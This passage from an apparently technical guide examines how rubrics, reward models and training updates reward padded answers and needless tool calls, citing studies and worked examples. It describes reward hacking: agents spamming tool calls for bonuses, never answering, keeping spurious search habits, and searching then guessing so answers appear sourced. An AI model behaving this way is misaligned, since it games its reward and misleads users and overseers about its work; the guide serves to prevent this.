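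Ziano, Yeung and colleagues later repeated the first two experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023). According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, they confirmed the result for paintings but not for the poem, and a revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results.

The effect also depends on what people believe about good work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think it takes talent. They did this openly in one experiment and through the order of the questions in the other. They concluded that what people infer from effort is highly malleable.

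These experiments tested how people judged art after hearing about the effort behind it. They don't show that people prefer long reports, but they give a reason to hide hours, token counts and numbers of searches from a human grader who should judge only the result. The grading instructions should also avoid suggesting that good research takes many sources. The experiments tested only people, but the same precautions are easy to take with a judge model.

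### One rubric, rewritten

Suppose the retailer's agent must report the size of the Portuguese electric-bicycle market, name the five largest sellers and recommend whether to enter. Two drafts give the same market size and cite a source that supports it.

The concise draft has 900 words. It lists five sellers, four of them correct, and recommends entering unless the retailer expects to sell fewer than 2,000 bicycles a year. The padded draft has 3,600 words. It names thirty companies in no particular order, including the right five, and recommends entering "subject to market conditions". About 2,000 of its words cover the history of the bicycle and the markets of neighbouring countries, and that material includes three false statements.

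The first rubric rewards signs of thoroughness:

| Criterion | Padded draft | Concise draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points per source consulted, up to 4 | 40 sources: 4 | 8 sources: 0.8 |
| 0.25 points per section, up to 3 | 12 sections: 3 | 4 sections: 1 |
| 0.25 points per caveat, up to 3 | 12 caveats: 3 | 2 caveats: 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 2.3 |

No criterion depends on whether the report is right. The rewritten rubric starts from what the retailer needs to receive, which is a figure, a list of five names and a decision:

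| Criterion | Padded draft | Concise draft |
|---|---|---|
| Market size: 3 points if the cited source gives the figure | 3 | 3 |
| Largest sellers: 1 point for each correct name among the first five listed | 2 | 4 |
| Recommendation: 1 point for a decision and 1 for a measurable condition that would reverse it | 1 | 2 |
| Each false statement elsewhere in the report: −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Every 100 words that help with none of the three items: −0.1 | −2 | 0 |
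| Total | 2.5 | 9 |

Cutting the 2,000 needless words and the three errors in them would raise the padded draft's score from 2.5 to 6. Under the first rubric, removing whole sections could only have lowered the score.

Counting only the first five names stops the agent from earning full marks by listing thirty. The deduction applies to words because an agent could avoid a per-section deduction by merging seven needless sections into one. A caveat earns points only if it states a condition that would change the decision. The new rubric gives no credit for consulting more sources, but it doesn't deduct points for searches either. Whether to penalize tool calls is a separate decision.

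The rewritten rubric takes more work to prepare because someone has to find out who the five largest sellers are before the agent starts. Similarly, a buyer who wants a fixed price has to specify the product in advance. The extra work is easier to justify for a rubric that will score thousands of drafts in training than for one that will score a single report.

The deductions could also discourage the agent from mentioning something useful that nobody asked about, such as a planned change in import duties. The developer can reserve one point for a finding outside the brief that would change the recommendation. Only one such finding should count, so that the agent is not rewarded for adding more. The developer still needs a padding test, because a judge will not deduct points for needless words it fails to detect.

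## Remove the length premium from reward models and training

The rewritten rubric for the bicycle report limits padding because someone decided what each part of the report was worth. A reward model instead learns a single score from people's choices between answers. If people favor longer answers, those answers will score higher, and the developer has no criterion to reword. The developer has to change the preference data, the reward model or the training update instead.

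### How a reward model learns to pay for length

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^−gap), to turn the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The formula is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. For each pair in the training data, the loss is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

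Suppose readers choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the formula also gives 55%, which requires a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. The reward model therefore learns to add about 0.2 points for the extra length, even though the readers' preference is too weak to notice in any single choice.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) documented the effect in three preference datasets. They trained a reward model on each, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

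| Preference data | Preferred answer is the longer one | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: people's choices between answers to questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack: upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD: machine-made preferences about conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt. WebGPT has the weakest preference for length but the strongest correlation. Its reward model predicted only 61.5% of people's choices, and if a reward model learns little about quality, even a small premium for length will explain most of the differences between its scores. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they tracked the score gaps during training. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs. Where the reward model was confident, it usually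 favored the longer answer, including in most of the cases it confidently got wrong.

### How training amplifies the premium

Developers usually add a penalty to the reward for moving too far from the starting model. The number β sets its strength. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the policy that maximizes the reward r minus this penalty:

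**new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)**

If β is 0.1, a premium of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to write the short and long versions equally often would write the long one 88% of the time. If β is 0.04, the figure is over 99%. Training on the choices of readers who preferred the longer answer 55% of the time can therefore produce a model that almost never writes the shorter one. Training usually stops before reaching this limit, but it moves the model in that direction.

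To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its starting model already gave answers close to the length limit.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

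**reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|**

The reward is highest at a target length set above the starting model's average. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. Models trained with the length formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained with learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, so what the reward models had learned about content gave them little advantage over the formula.

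A preference for length in the panel, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge is possible, cannot fully explain these results. They also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and picked the longest. On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model kept the trained model from repeating itself, so it had to add description instead. Removing a length premium may therefore also remove some useful content.

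### Penalize length or balance the data

The simplest correction leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a length penalty from its score. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty that grew with each token. On RLCD, this cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the uncorrected model's only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise during training. A penalty that applied only past a length threshold failed in similar ways. So did leaving long answers out of the update, except on WebGPT. Wherever these changes to the training step worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's.

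Correcting the data had more promising but uneven results. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, well below their starting length, and the annotators preferred them to the uncorrected model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

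Adding pairs worked better than removing them. Each new pair ranked a rejected answer to the question above a preferred answer to a different question, so the reward model had to learn whether an answer was relevant. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

A developer can go further and write pairs in which length and content vary separately. For the bicycle report, one pair could contain two 900-word versions, one with the right sellers and one with two wrong names, and the label would favor the correct version. Another pair could contain the same findings in 900 words and in 1,800, labeled as a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tie works like two opposite choices, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. As in a padding test, someone has to check that the longer version adds nothing.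 If the question asks for 1,800 words, the label should favor the version that complies, so that the reward model learns to tell from the request when length matters.

### Give length its own output

*ODIN* (2024), by Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues, leaves the preferences as they are and separates length from quality inside the reward model:

1. The reward model gets two outputs, called heads, which read the same internal representation of an answer. Training fits the sum of their scores to people's choices.
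2. An extra loss term pushes the length head's score to correlate with the number of tokens, and the quality head's score not to.
3. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the answer.
4. The developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

With ρ for correlation, the loss in the second step is

**|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)**

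It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head doesn't track it at all.

In a test on about 22,000 comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and eight college students also judged policies trained on the quality head to be better than others with responses of about the same length. A plain length penalty also helped, but less.

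*ODIN* still favored longer answers more than readers did, despite a near-zero correlation with length. It chose correctly 82.4% of the time when the longer answer was better, but only 45.4% when the shorter one was. That is worse than chance, though better than the uncorrected model's 39.3%. Readers preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that *ODIN* picked the longer answer about 73% of the time and the uncorrected model about 78%.

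This is likely because the loss measures correlation across answers to different questions. The quality head can still favor longer answers to the same question, which matters when ranking a policy's drafts.

### Fit the shape of the bias first

*ODIN* and the length penalty also assume that reward rises linearly with length. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that their reward model's score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off, and in some cases fell slightly for longer answers.

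A constant penalty cannot fit such a curve. Suppose that the premium grows by 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and then stays at 2 points, and that a developer subtracts 0.01 points per token:

| Tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for length | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After the penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Padding a 50-token answer to 100 tokens still raises its score by half a point, while a 300-token answer loses a point even if it needs that length.

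Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, starts by training an ordinary reward model with its bias intact. A small second network learns to predict the reward from an answer's token count alone, so its prediction captures the part of the reward that length can explain, whatever the shape of the relationship. The reward model then trains further on people's choices, with an added loss that penalizes any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps because the bias changes as the correction proceeds.

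The table shows how often four versions of a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people's choices. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the share of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer (58%).

| Reward model | Correct when the longer answer is better | Correct when the shorter answer is better | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
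| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | about 63% |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% |

FiMi-RM came closest to choosing the longer answer as often as people did. All four had an overall accuracy of about 70%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no difference between them.

The correction also helped when Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers. With GPT-4 as the judge and a statistical adjustment for length, the chosen answers beat the starting model's answers 72.6% of the time with FiMi-RM, 71.4% with *ODIN* and 68.3% with no correction. The average answer fell from 148 tokens without correction to 125 with FiMi-RM and 115 with *ODIN*. When they used the reward models to label pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward signal,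 the correction raised the win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and cut the average length from 254 tokens to 174.

Neither test lets a policy adapt to the corrected reward over hundreds of updates. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether length and preference should be uncorrelated, since people often have good reasons to value detail.

### Some newer reward models penalize length instead

The bias may no longer favor long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on grade-school math, where extra explanation does not change whether the result is right. Each question had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a rewritten version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would rank the short and long correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

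| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Only the oldest model favored length. The other four, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The rewriting may have introduced some mistakes that justified part of the drop, but the longer versions were supposed to keep the correct result, and the competing answer was wrong.

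The correction in the last column needs no retraining. It averages the reward model's internal activations over the long answers, subtracts the average over the short ones and scales the difference to get a direction p of length one. Before scoring a new answer with activations h, the program removes the part that lies along p:

**corrected h = h − (p · h) p**

This step removes the model's sensitivity to the direction, so it can weaken a bias either for or against length. It narrowed the gap between long and short answers in all five models, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa fell to about chance in both versions, so its earlier 83.7% apparently came from length rather than any ability to check math.

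The fix carried over reasonably well to other material. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new math questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied answers in RewardBench2, but the model gave longer math answers lower scores. A developer who added a length penalty because of the overall correlation would have strengthened the bias against long math answers.

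### Keep the reward for answers that need length

Even when a reward model favors length, removing that preference everywhere worsens answers to questions that need a full response. Bu and colleagues raised this objection in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025). According to *One Bias After Another*, they observed that existing corrections often overshoot and hurt performance.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measures the trade-off for a length penalty and for a local regression, which estimates the usual reward for answers of about the same length and subtracts it. The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, on pairs from RewardBench.

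| Correction | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| Local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| Neuron-level correction | 95.3% | 78.0% |

Here the penalty and the regression both look worthwhile, losing less than 2 points on one side and gaining 7 or 8 on the other. The regression did much worse on RM-Bench, which tests whether style interferes with a reward model's scoring of content. It raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% where the plainer answer was better, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% where the more elaborate answer was better. Overall accuracy was unchanged at 71.3%.

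The last row of the table shows Shinoda and colleagues' own method. It finds the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with length or with one of four other surface features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median values. This avoids the trade-off, but for FsfairX that is largely because it barely changes the length bias. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better rose by only 0.1 points.

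The same choice came up when Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected scores to train Llama-3-8B. The length penalty shortened the model's answers by about a fifth. The model's raw win rate fell from 49.7% to 46.9%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 44.0%. The neuron-level correction barely changed the length and raised the raw win rate to 51.2% and the length-adjusted rate to 39.5%. The win rates alone don't show whether the judge was rewarding padding or useful detail. A developer who thinks it was padding would choose the length penalty, and one who thinks it was useful detail would choose the neuron-level correction.

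According to Zhao and colleagues, Bu and colleagues address the trade-off with a component that reweights the reward based on the prompt. A request for a date and a request for a legal opinion can therefore receive different corrections. This is the most sensible design in principle because the policy writes the answer but not the prompt, so it cannot improve the weight by padding. However, the component must correctly estimate how much detail each question needs. Lamparth and colleagues also list Bu and colleagues' work as one of five in which a correction lowered true quality in at least one reported setting.

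### Check whether the pressure moves elsewhere

A correction can remove the preference for length and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call reward bias substitution. Reward models also respond to other surface features, such as a confident tone, and when length no longer raises the reward, training pushes the policy harder toward the features that still do.

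They demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended facts) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
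| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the penalty was harmless. Training without the penalty did not change the original model's accuracy or confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

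The cause of the accuracy loss is less certain than the loss itself. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. The penalty may also have overcorrected, leading the policy to drop useful working along with the hedges. This is more plausible because the reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, already marked down long math answers even before the penalty.

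Developers often miss such failures because they test a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and change only the starting policy. That change turns a success into a failure because the policy goes on to write answers that the test set doesn't represent.

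They found the same gap in practice when they retested the local regression on five reward models. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval's questions, the regression cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newer reward models penalized length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. In one case, the correction lowered accuracy on math questions by 3.6 points when the model chose the best answer. The activation-based correction from *One Bias After Another*, which shares several authors with this work, improved results for four of the five reward models.

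Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They recommend using the corrected reward in a short training run, or to select the best of several answers, starting from at least two different policies. The developer should then measure correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. Flattery should be measured because it can also accompany shorter answers. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, though, the length penalty caused no clear change in flattery.

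### Length can also come from the training update

Even if a developer removes all length bias from the reward, or uses an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answers can still grow longer because some training updates treat long and short answers differently.

GRPO, the method in that experiment, converts each answer's score into an advantage, which says how far it was above or below the group of answers to the same question:

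**advantage = (score − group average) / group spread**

In its original form, GRPO then averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the answer's length. A longer wrong answer can therefore get a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001.

Take a group of eight answers, four right and four wrong, which gives advantages of +1 and −1:

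| Answers | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token, divided by own length | Push per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Two wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Two wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Training discourages the short wrong answers ten times as strongly per token as the long ones, so the policy's later wrong answers are more likely to be long. Right answers have the opposite effect, because training reinforces short ones more strongly per token than long ones. If long and short answers were right equally often, the two effects would cancel on average. When long answers are wrong more often, the update does too little to discourage them.

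A padding test on the score would not detect this, since the score does not include length. The developer has to plot the lengths of right and wrong answers separately during training. If only the wrong answers keep getting longer, the update is a likely cause.

Dr. GRPO, a correction from 2025, divides by the same constant for every answer, as in the last column of the table. Each token in a wrong answer then gets the same push, whatever the answer's length. The choice of constant affects only the overall size of the update.

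Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the spread of scores in the group, which matters whenever the reward still contains a small length premium. With that division, scores of 7.3 and 7.5 that differ only because of length affect training as strongly as scores of 3 and 9. Without it, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.1 for the first pair and −3 and +3 for the second, so differences in quality affect training far more than the premium does.

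However, changing the update cannot fix a biased reward. ReMax, one of the training methods in *ODIN*, multiplies the advantage by the log-probability of the whole answer without dividing by length. Correcting the reward still improved the trade-off between length and quality under ReMax. A developer who sees answers growing therefore has to check the reward and the update separately.

### Penalize reasoning only when it stops helping

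Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning can be what makes the answer right. In Sreenivas and Larson's experiment, cutting the DeepSeek model's reasoning from 5,000 tokens to 2,000 would save 60% of the tokens but lower accuracy from 87% to 47%.

Hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so testing whether reasoning helps requires giving the model the same questions under several token limits and measuring how accuracy changes. Reasoning beyond the point where a higher limit stops raising accuracy is padding.

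The same measurements can set the size of a penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.05. Going from 2,000 tokens to 5,000 raises the DeepSeek model's expected reward by 0.40 before the penalty and adds 0.15 to the penalty, so training should preserve the longer reasoning. If each 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.2, the same step adds 0.60 to the penalty, and a policy that maximizes its reward will stop early and make more mistakes. If another 3,000 tokens raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, even the smaller penalty would outweigh the gain.

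A penalty without a cap can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0 before a penalty of 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens, a right answer of 6,000 tokens ends up at −0.2 and a wrong one of 500 tokens at −0.1. Capping the total penalty at 0.5 prevents this, because a right answer then scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.

Hard limits need similar care. If the developer stops every answer at 3,000 tokens and marks unfinished ones as wrong, training will discourage sound reasoning that needed more room. Leaving unfinished answers out of the update avoids this but also removes any pressure to finish. A penalty that rises gradually before the limit encourages shorter answers without treating an almost finished solution as a failure. The developer should still measure accuracy on open-ended questions before and after adding the penalty,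 since the multiple-choice scores in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment did not reveal the damage.

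## Reward tool calls only when they help

An agent's tool calls raise the same problem as its reasoning, because some make the answer right and others add nothing. They are also easy to count, so a developer can include a bonus or penalty for them in the reward. For an extra call that leaves the result unchanged, the reward adds b and subtracts k.

| Reward design | b and k | What training favors |
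|---|---|---|
| Calls earn reward | b above zero, k zero | More calls, whether or not they help |
| Calls cost nothing | Both zero | Calls that help, along with any needless habits the agent picks up |
| Calls carry a price | k above b | Fewer calls, including useful ones if the price is too high |

### Calls that earn reward

A developer whose agent rarely uses its tools might add a reward for each successful call. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls the usual result "tool-spam", in which the policy makes many redundant calls to collect the bonus. A bonus for working in parallel similarly causes the agent in charge to start sub-agents that do nothing useful. A rubric that gives points for each source consulted also rewards activity whether or not it helps.

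In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding only the right calls solves this problem. Their agent answered chemistry questions using tools such as a compound database and a molar-mass calculator. Each question came with a reference chain of two to six correct calls, 3.15 on average. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with several rewards, including recall and F1. Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's own calls that were in the reference chain.

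| Result on 200 test questions | Trained on recall | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls to a tool already used | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Episodes that ended without an answer | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Recall of the right tools | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 19.7% | 94.3% |

The agent trained on recall found nearly every tool it needed and almost never answered the question. Its reward did not depend on the answer. One more call might match a reference call it had missed and could not lower the score, whereas answering would end the episode, so the agent had no reason to stop. (Dariani and colleagues do not explain how the average of 18.33 fits their stated budget of 16 calls.)

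Suppose that a question needs three calls and the agent makes 18, including those three:

recall = 3/3 = 1

precision = 3/18 = 0.17

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.29

An agent that stopped after the three needed calls would score 1 on both recall and F1, so the 15 extra calls left recall unchanged but lowered F1 by 0.71. The F1 reward also eliminated the unanswered episodes, even though it didn't depend on the answer, because any further call would have lowered the score.

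A speculative call raises the expected F1 score if its chance of matching a missing reference call is more than half the current F1. An agent that has made two of three needed calls and no others has an F1 of 0.8, so a third call is worth making if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. Correcting a mistake also raises the score. If the agent makes two right calls and one with a mistyped argument, its F1 is 0.67. Repeating the failed call correctly raises that to 0.86, even though the failed attempt still counts against it.

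The precision term clearly fixed the reward, and the effect is too large to be chance. It is harder to know how widely the fix applies, because the experiment covered one benchmark and one small model. The experiment also needed a list of the right calls for every question. Nobody could write that list for the electric-bicycle report, because a good second search depends on what the first one finds.

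Even a perfect list would describe the work and not the result. Dariani and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B first on worked examples and then with the F1 reward. The second stage raised the F1 of its tool choices from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. That drop is 11 questions out of 200, so it could be chance. But a reward that ignores the answer doesn't penalize the model for getting it wrong.

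Two remedies in the survey keep a bonus for tool calls but limit the harm it does. One gives the bonus only if the whole task succeeds, but if the bonus grows with the number of calls, a successful agent still gains by adding more. The other removes the bonus gradually. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct several sub-agents, reduced their bonuses for parallel work to zero during training. The second remedy makes more sense, because an agent may need encouragement to try a tool but should not need it once the tool improves its results.

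### Calls that cost nothing

An outcome reward neither favors needless calls nor discourages them. GRPO gives each trajectory a single advantage, so if an agent searches the web, ignores what it finds and still answers correctly, training reinforces the search along with the rest of the trajectory. An agent that picks up a habit of searching for some unrelated reason can therefore keep it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately trained such a habit into a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 math problems, where a Python interpreter helps. In one run, they put a tag resembling a web-index reference in front of every factual question and none of the math problems. The tag carried no information. After training, they put the same tag in front of math problems.

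The table shows the results on tagged problems from two math tests, the grade-school GSM8K and the much harder DeepMath.

| Training | GSM8K search rate | GSM8K accuracy | DeepMath search rate | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 1.5% | 86.8% | 2.1% | 59.0% |
| Tag on factual questions | 40.1% | 83.0% | 22.6% | 53.4% |
| Tag, plus a price for needless calls | 0.2% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

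When the tag was missing, the agent in the second row searched on less than 1% of GSM8K problems and 3% of DeepMath problems, so the tag clearly triggered the searches. In the first row, which had no planted tag, the outcome reward produced few needless searches, so it allows padding but does not cause it. With a different cue, the effect disappeared when 70% or fewer of the examples containing the cue were search questions, so a real dataset would need a strong accidental pattern to have the same effect.

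Yang and colleagues removed the habit by adding a price. For each call, a judge model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question, the name of the tool and what the agent typed into it. It then decides whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. If so, the agent loses 0.5 points:

**reward = 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one − 0.5 × number of needless calls**

Necessary calls earn no reward, so the agent cannot raise its score just by making more of them. But the penalty for needless calls is large. A right answer with two needless calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with none, and a right answer with three scores below 0. A call that the judge considers needless is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points.

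The judge's instructions therefore matter, and they count double-checking as unnecessary. For the bicycle report, the agent could lose half a point for confirming the market size in a second source, even though a careful buyer might want that check. The judge also isn't given what the tool returned, and its standard is what a competent model would need, not what this agent needs. A small model may need a calculator for a sum that a large one can do unaided.

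The published results cover only math problems, where the agent should make almost no web searches. They show that the penalty stopped needless searches, but they don't show that the agent learned when to search, because an agent that had given up searching altogether would have produced the same figures. To tell the difference, a developer would also have to measure the agent's search rate and accuracy on the factual questions. Yang and colleagues also ran each setting only once, for 30 updates, so accuracy differences of a few points mean little.

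### Calls that carry a price

Penalizing every tool call can do harm when a question is hard. Suppose an agent needs about five searches to have any chance of answering, and even then succeeds only one time in eight. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each call is penalized 0.1, searching earns 0.125 on average but loses 0.5 in penalties, for an expected score of −0.375. Guessing without searching scores about 0, so training teaches the agent to stop searching on questions it can answer only by searching.

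*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to uniform penalties, particularly early in training, before the agent has learned to use its tools well. It also objects to hard limits on tool calls, which can cut off good work, as token limits can.

Their method, EAPO, charges for extra calls mainly on questions that the agent already finds easy:

1. The agent attempts each question 16 times, and the program disables its tools in at least two of those attempts.
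2. The program calculates the question's difficulty d, which is the share of attempts that were wrong.
3. It finds the smallest number of calls in any right attempt.
4. It multiplies each attempt's score by d + (1 − d) × e^−(calls − smallest number).

Disabling the tools in some attempts shows whether the agent needs them. If every attempt included at least one call, the smallest number of calls would never be zero, and an unnecessary first call would not be penalized. The table applies the formula to correct answers on two questions.

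| Question | d | Fewest calls in a right attempt | Reward with the fewest calls | Reward with three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 14 of 16 attempts right | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Hard: 2 of 16 attempts right | 0.875 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |

The same three calls lowered the score by 0.83 points on the easy question and 0.12 on the hard one. Because the formula multiplies instead of subtracting, a right answer always scores above zero, and a wrong answer to a math question scores 0 whether the model searched or guessed.

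The multiplication in the published formula also shrinks the penalty for faulty formatting, which is a score of −1. Three extra calls on the easy question would turn −1 into −0.17, so a malformed attempt scores higher when it calls more tools. A developer who uses the formula should apply it only to positive scores.

Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with ordinary GRPO on five math tests and four sets of questions that require searching an encyclopedia. They report improvements of 7% to 10%, which are relative gains. In points, averaged over the nine tests, the changes are as follows:

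| Model | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.9 | 49.6 | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 | 58.2 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 53.8 | 1.97 | 1.49 |

The penalty on tool calls explains only part of the improvement, because EAPO also changes how strongly training adjusts individual tokens. But removing only the penalty from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's training raised its calls on HotpotQA, one of the search tests, from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and lowered its score from 54.1 to 51.2, so the extra searches did not help on that test.

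The results are less convincing on easy questions, where the penalty for tool calls should matter most. For the same model, calls fell only on the search tests, from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On math, they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The untrained model solved 90.2% of GSM8K's grade-school problems without tools. After EAPO, it solved 92.0% and still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 under GRPO. One possible explanation is that the agent learned to do without tools mainly when told to, since its tool-free attempts used a prompt that forbade them.

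The experiment also doesn't show whether adjusting the tool-call penalty for question difficulty works better than a small uniform penalty, because none of the methods that Chen and colleagues compared with EAPO used a uniform one. The arithmetic supports their objection to uniform penalties, and they found that too large a penalty lowered accuracy even with the difficulty adjustment. They also say that a proper test would need questions ranging from easy to hard, since existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard ones.

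### Calls that only look like research

A penalty per call doesn't stop an agent from making a reasonable number of searches and ignoring the results. According to another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an agent may call a search tool and then guess the answer from what it already knew. If the guess is right, the agent still earns the full outcome reward, and the reader sees an answer that appears to be based on sources the agent didn't use.

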